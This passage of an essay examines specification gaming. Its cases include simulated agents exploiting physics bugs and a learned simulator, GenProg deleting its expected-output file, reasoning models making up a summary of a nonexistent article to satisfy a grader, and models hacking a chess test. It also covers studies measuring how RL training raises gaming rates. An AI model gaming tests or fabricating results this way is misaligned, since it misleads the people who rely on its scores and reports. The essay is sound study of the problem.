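A single project gives better evidence for her point, since it had several loopholes and closing one did not reveal the others. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases that Krakovna co-authored, describes how OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The playing area had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned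 to push ramps out through a corner of the new walls so that the seekers could not use them, and the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the hiders' defences.

The list cannot be used to estimate how often agents cheat, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed, found interesting and submitted. Krakovna then checks each submission against the definition, accepting clear hacks and leaving out solutions that are merely poor. Nobody submits agents that did their task as intended, such as a robot that balanced its ball, so the 69 entries could have come from 700 training projects or 7 million. Publicity also affects how fast the list grows. According to a comment in a discussion of *Specification gaming examples in AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions.

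Counting entries by method doesn't show how often each method leads to cheating either. In the revised copy, evolutionary methods and RL each account for about 25 entries, but nobody knows how many projects used each method without incident. Some labels are also imprecise. The entry for *World Models*, a later study by Ha, is labeled "Reinforcement learning", although Ha trained that agent with CMA-ES, the same method that produced the trick with the ball.

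Dharna and colleagues' collection is more accurate than Krakovna's list. Researchers involved in the work gave new first-hand accounts of 16 of the 26 cases, and the collection mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. But Dharna and colleagues also chose cases because they were surprising, so their collection is no better than Krakovna's for estimating how often agents cheat.

### Three ways a simulator can be wrong

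Ha's case involved a design gap. Comparing it with cases that involved a physics bug and an error in a learned simulator shows which kinds of cheating would still work outside the simulator.

The example of a physics bug comes from Code Bullet, a programmer who makes videos about AI. In 2019 he trained a simulated figure to walk in Box2D, the simulator Ha had also used for his two-legged walker. The figure hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. According to the list, one leg passed into the other, and the overlap produced "phantom forces" that pushed the figure along. A real robot could not move this way because its legs are solid.

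Another entry shows how such a force can arise. In a 2013 study of soft robots, body parts sank into the floor between time steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, which gave the robots extra energy. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s, warned that evolution would "inevitably" find any bug that leaked energy. Branwen notes that two researchers who tried to reproduce Sims's work in 2001 had to add many checks because their creatures kept breaking the physics engine. This is only one replication attempt, but it suggests that physics bugs are a common hazard when a search rewards speed and can redesign the body.

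The learned simulator comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), published four months after the ball experiment. They trained neural networks to imitate a game instead of writing a simulator by hand. The game, based on *Doom*, puts the player in a room with monsters that shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the pass mark is an average above 750 over 100 games.

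Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, called M, learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. M took the player's action as input, so it could stand in for the game. They used CMA-ES to train a small controller with 1,088 parameters using only M's predictions, then tested the controller in the real game.

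In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the player moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. This was possible because the monsters existed only as predictions, which depended partly on the player's own actions. The controller also received M's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The Minitaur needed no such access, because its policy could benefit from the hole even though it could not sense the cargo.

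To make M harder to exploit, they added randomness to its predictions. A setting called temperature controls the amount. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across games.

| Temperature | Score inside the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
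| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful for it, although they survived almost to the end inside M. Of the five controllers, the one with the highest simulated score had the lowest real score.

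However, the first row is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. At a temperature of 0.10, M stopped producing fireballs whatever the player did. Almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum, so CMA-ES didn't need to find an exploit. The disappearing fireballs are a better example, because the controller had to move in a particular way to make them disappear.

More randomness helped up to a point. At a setting of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the simulator, because the noise had made the simulator harder than the game. At 1.30, training was so difficult that the controller only just reached the pass mark. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting only by testing the controllers in the real game. A designer without a safe or cheap way to test in reality cannot do this.

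The third of Ha's cases on the list, "Long legs", is the walker that grew tall enough to reach the exit by falling over.

### Does any of this matter outside a simulator?

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the real world has no simulator bugs, but they argue that many of these cases still matter because the underlying problem is designers' false assumptions. Code Bullet assumed that the simulated legs would behave like solid objects, and the search exploited the fact that they didn't. Designers also make false assumptions about the real world, often without noticing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic management system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

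The answer works better for some cases than for others. If a robot learns to slide on forces that exist only in the simulator, the first test on hardware will make the failure obvious, though it may waste time and perhaps break the robot. The controllers that did well only inside M failed just as plainly in the real game. But the ball trick could work outside the simulator, because a real Minitaur with a large enough hole could also walk around with a ball inside it. If the designers scored the real robot by whether the ball touched the floor, the test would look like a success.

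The traffic system is hypothetical, but searches have exploited real hardware. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit board. As Dharna and colleagues describe it, the circuit was supposed to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell had left out capacitors, which usually set the frequency, to force an unusual solution. To give the search somewhere to start, they also rewarded any output, even noise.

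One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio, using tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The fitness test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were stable enough over that time to score well. The experiment used no simulator, so a simulator bug could not explain the result. Bird and Layzell's scoring rule did not distinguish between signals the circuit generated and signals it picked up.

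A simpler case on the list involves a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors, so it learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. The only source is the owner's social media post, which makes it weaker evidence than the radio case. As in Ha's case, the code measured contact in one place, and the robot shifted its collisions to another.

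For software, the simulator and reality are largely the same. GenProg, an evolutionary program for repairing other programs, compared a program's output with a file containing the correct output. According to the list, it learned to delete that file and have the program output nothing. GenProg was working with ordinary files on an ordinary computer. AI agents that write code work in the same kind of environment, so a loophole there can also exist where people use the agents.

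### Do better optimisers exploit more?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so designing tasks accurately matters more as algorithms improve. Branwen makes the stronger claim that when the reward is wrong, improving the algorithm makes it more useless or dangerous, perhaps abruptly.

The hide-and-seek agents are some evidence for this. Box surfing appeared only after 380 million rounds of training, when the researchers thought the agents had no new strategies left to find. The environment and the training method had not changed, so the extra training probably explains it.

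Recent tests have measured how often language models game their tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. According to the prompt, the grader would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. A model gamed the task if it made up an answer without mentioning the missing description. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

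To measure the effect of training, they compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with RL to reason through problems. The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems.

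Part of the increase may reflect a greater ability to cheat rather than a greater inclination, which is the mechanism Krakovna and colleagues had in mind. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models struggled to make progress in some of the more complicated settings, which left them unable to cheat. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) describes a test in which models had to beat a chess program. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the test without prompting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work, so at least some of the models that usually played fairly were able to cheat.

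Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at different levels of effort. All six cheated more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all. Explicitly telling models not to exploit the task, or allowing them to give up, reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it.

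These rates come from settings designed to contain a loophole and from models dating from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how often AI systems cheat in general. The study also compares trained models, whereas the claim about Ha's robot concerns the search that trains a policy. Still, the study has a fixed set of tasks and a count of successes and failures, which the list lacks, and its results favour the view that stronger training against a score tends to produce more gaming.

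Weak optimisers also cheat when cheating is easy. The controller that made fireballs disappear was a single-layer network. In battles based on the video game *StarCraft II*, agents learned to leave the area where they had control, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues point out that this was much simpler than learning to coordinate a team.

It is also unclear whether ES or RL is more likely to find such shortcuts. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose trainers removed the rule that ended a run when its torso dropped too low. It fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet almost entirely off the ground. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier made a six-legged robot flip onto its back and move without using its feet. Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance as evidence that such shortcuts are normal for both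 methods. But both experiments used algorithms designed to collect a wide variety of behaviours, so the researchers were partly looking for odd gaits. A fairer test would give ES and RL the same flawed task and an ordinary reward, as Qiu and colleagues did when they trained language models to give concise answers.

Whether a better search would have stopped Ha's robot from cheating depends on which behaviour earns more reward. In OpenAI's boat-racing experiment, another case on the list, the agent circled a lagoon hitting targets and scored about 20% more than human players did. A stronger search would not abandon a trick that scores higher than finishing the race. Ha's robot probably earned the same reward for each metre walked, wherever the ball was. If a robot could walk faster with the ball balanced on its back than with it lodged in the hole, and rarely dropped it, a strong enough search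 would eventually stop using the hole. If both ways of walking were equally fast, even a perfect search would not favour balancing.
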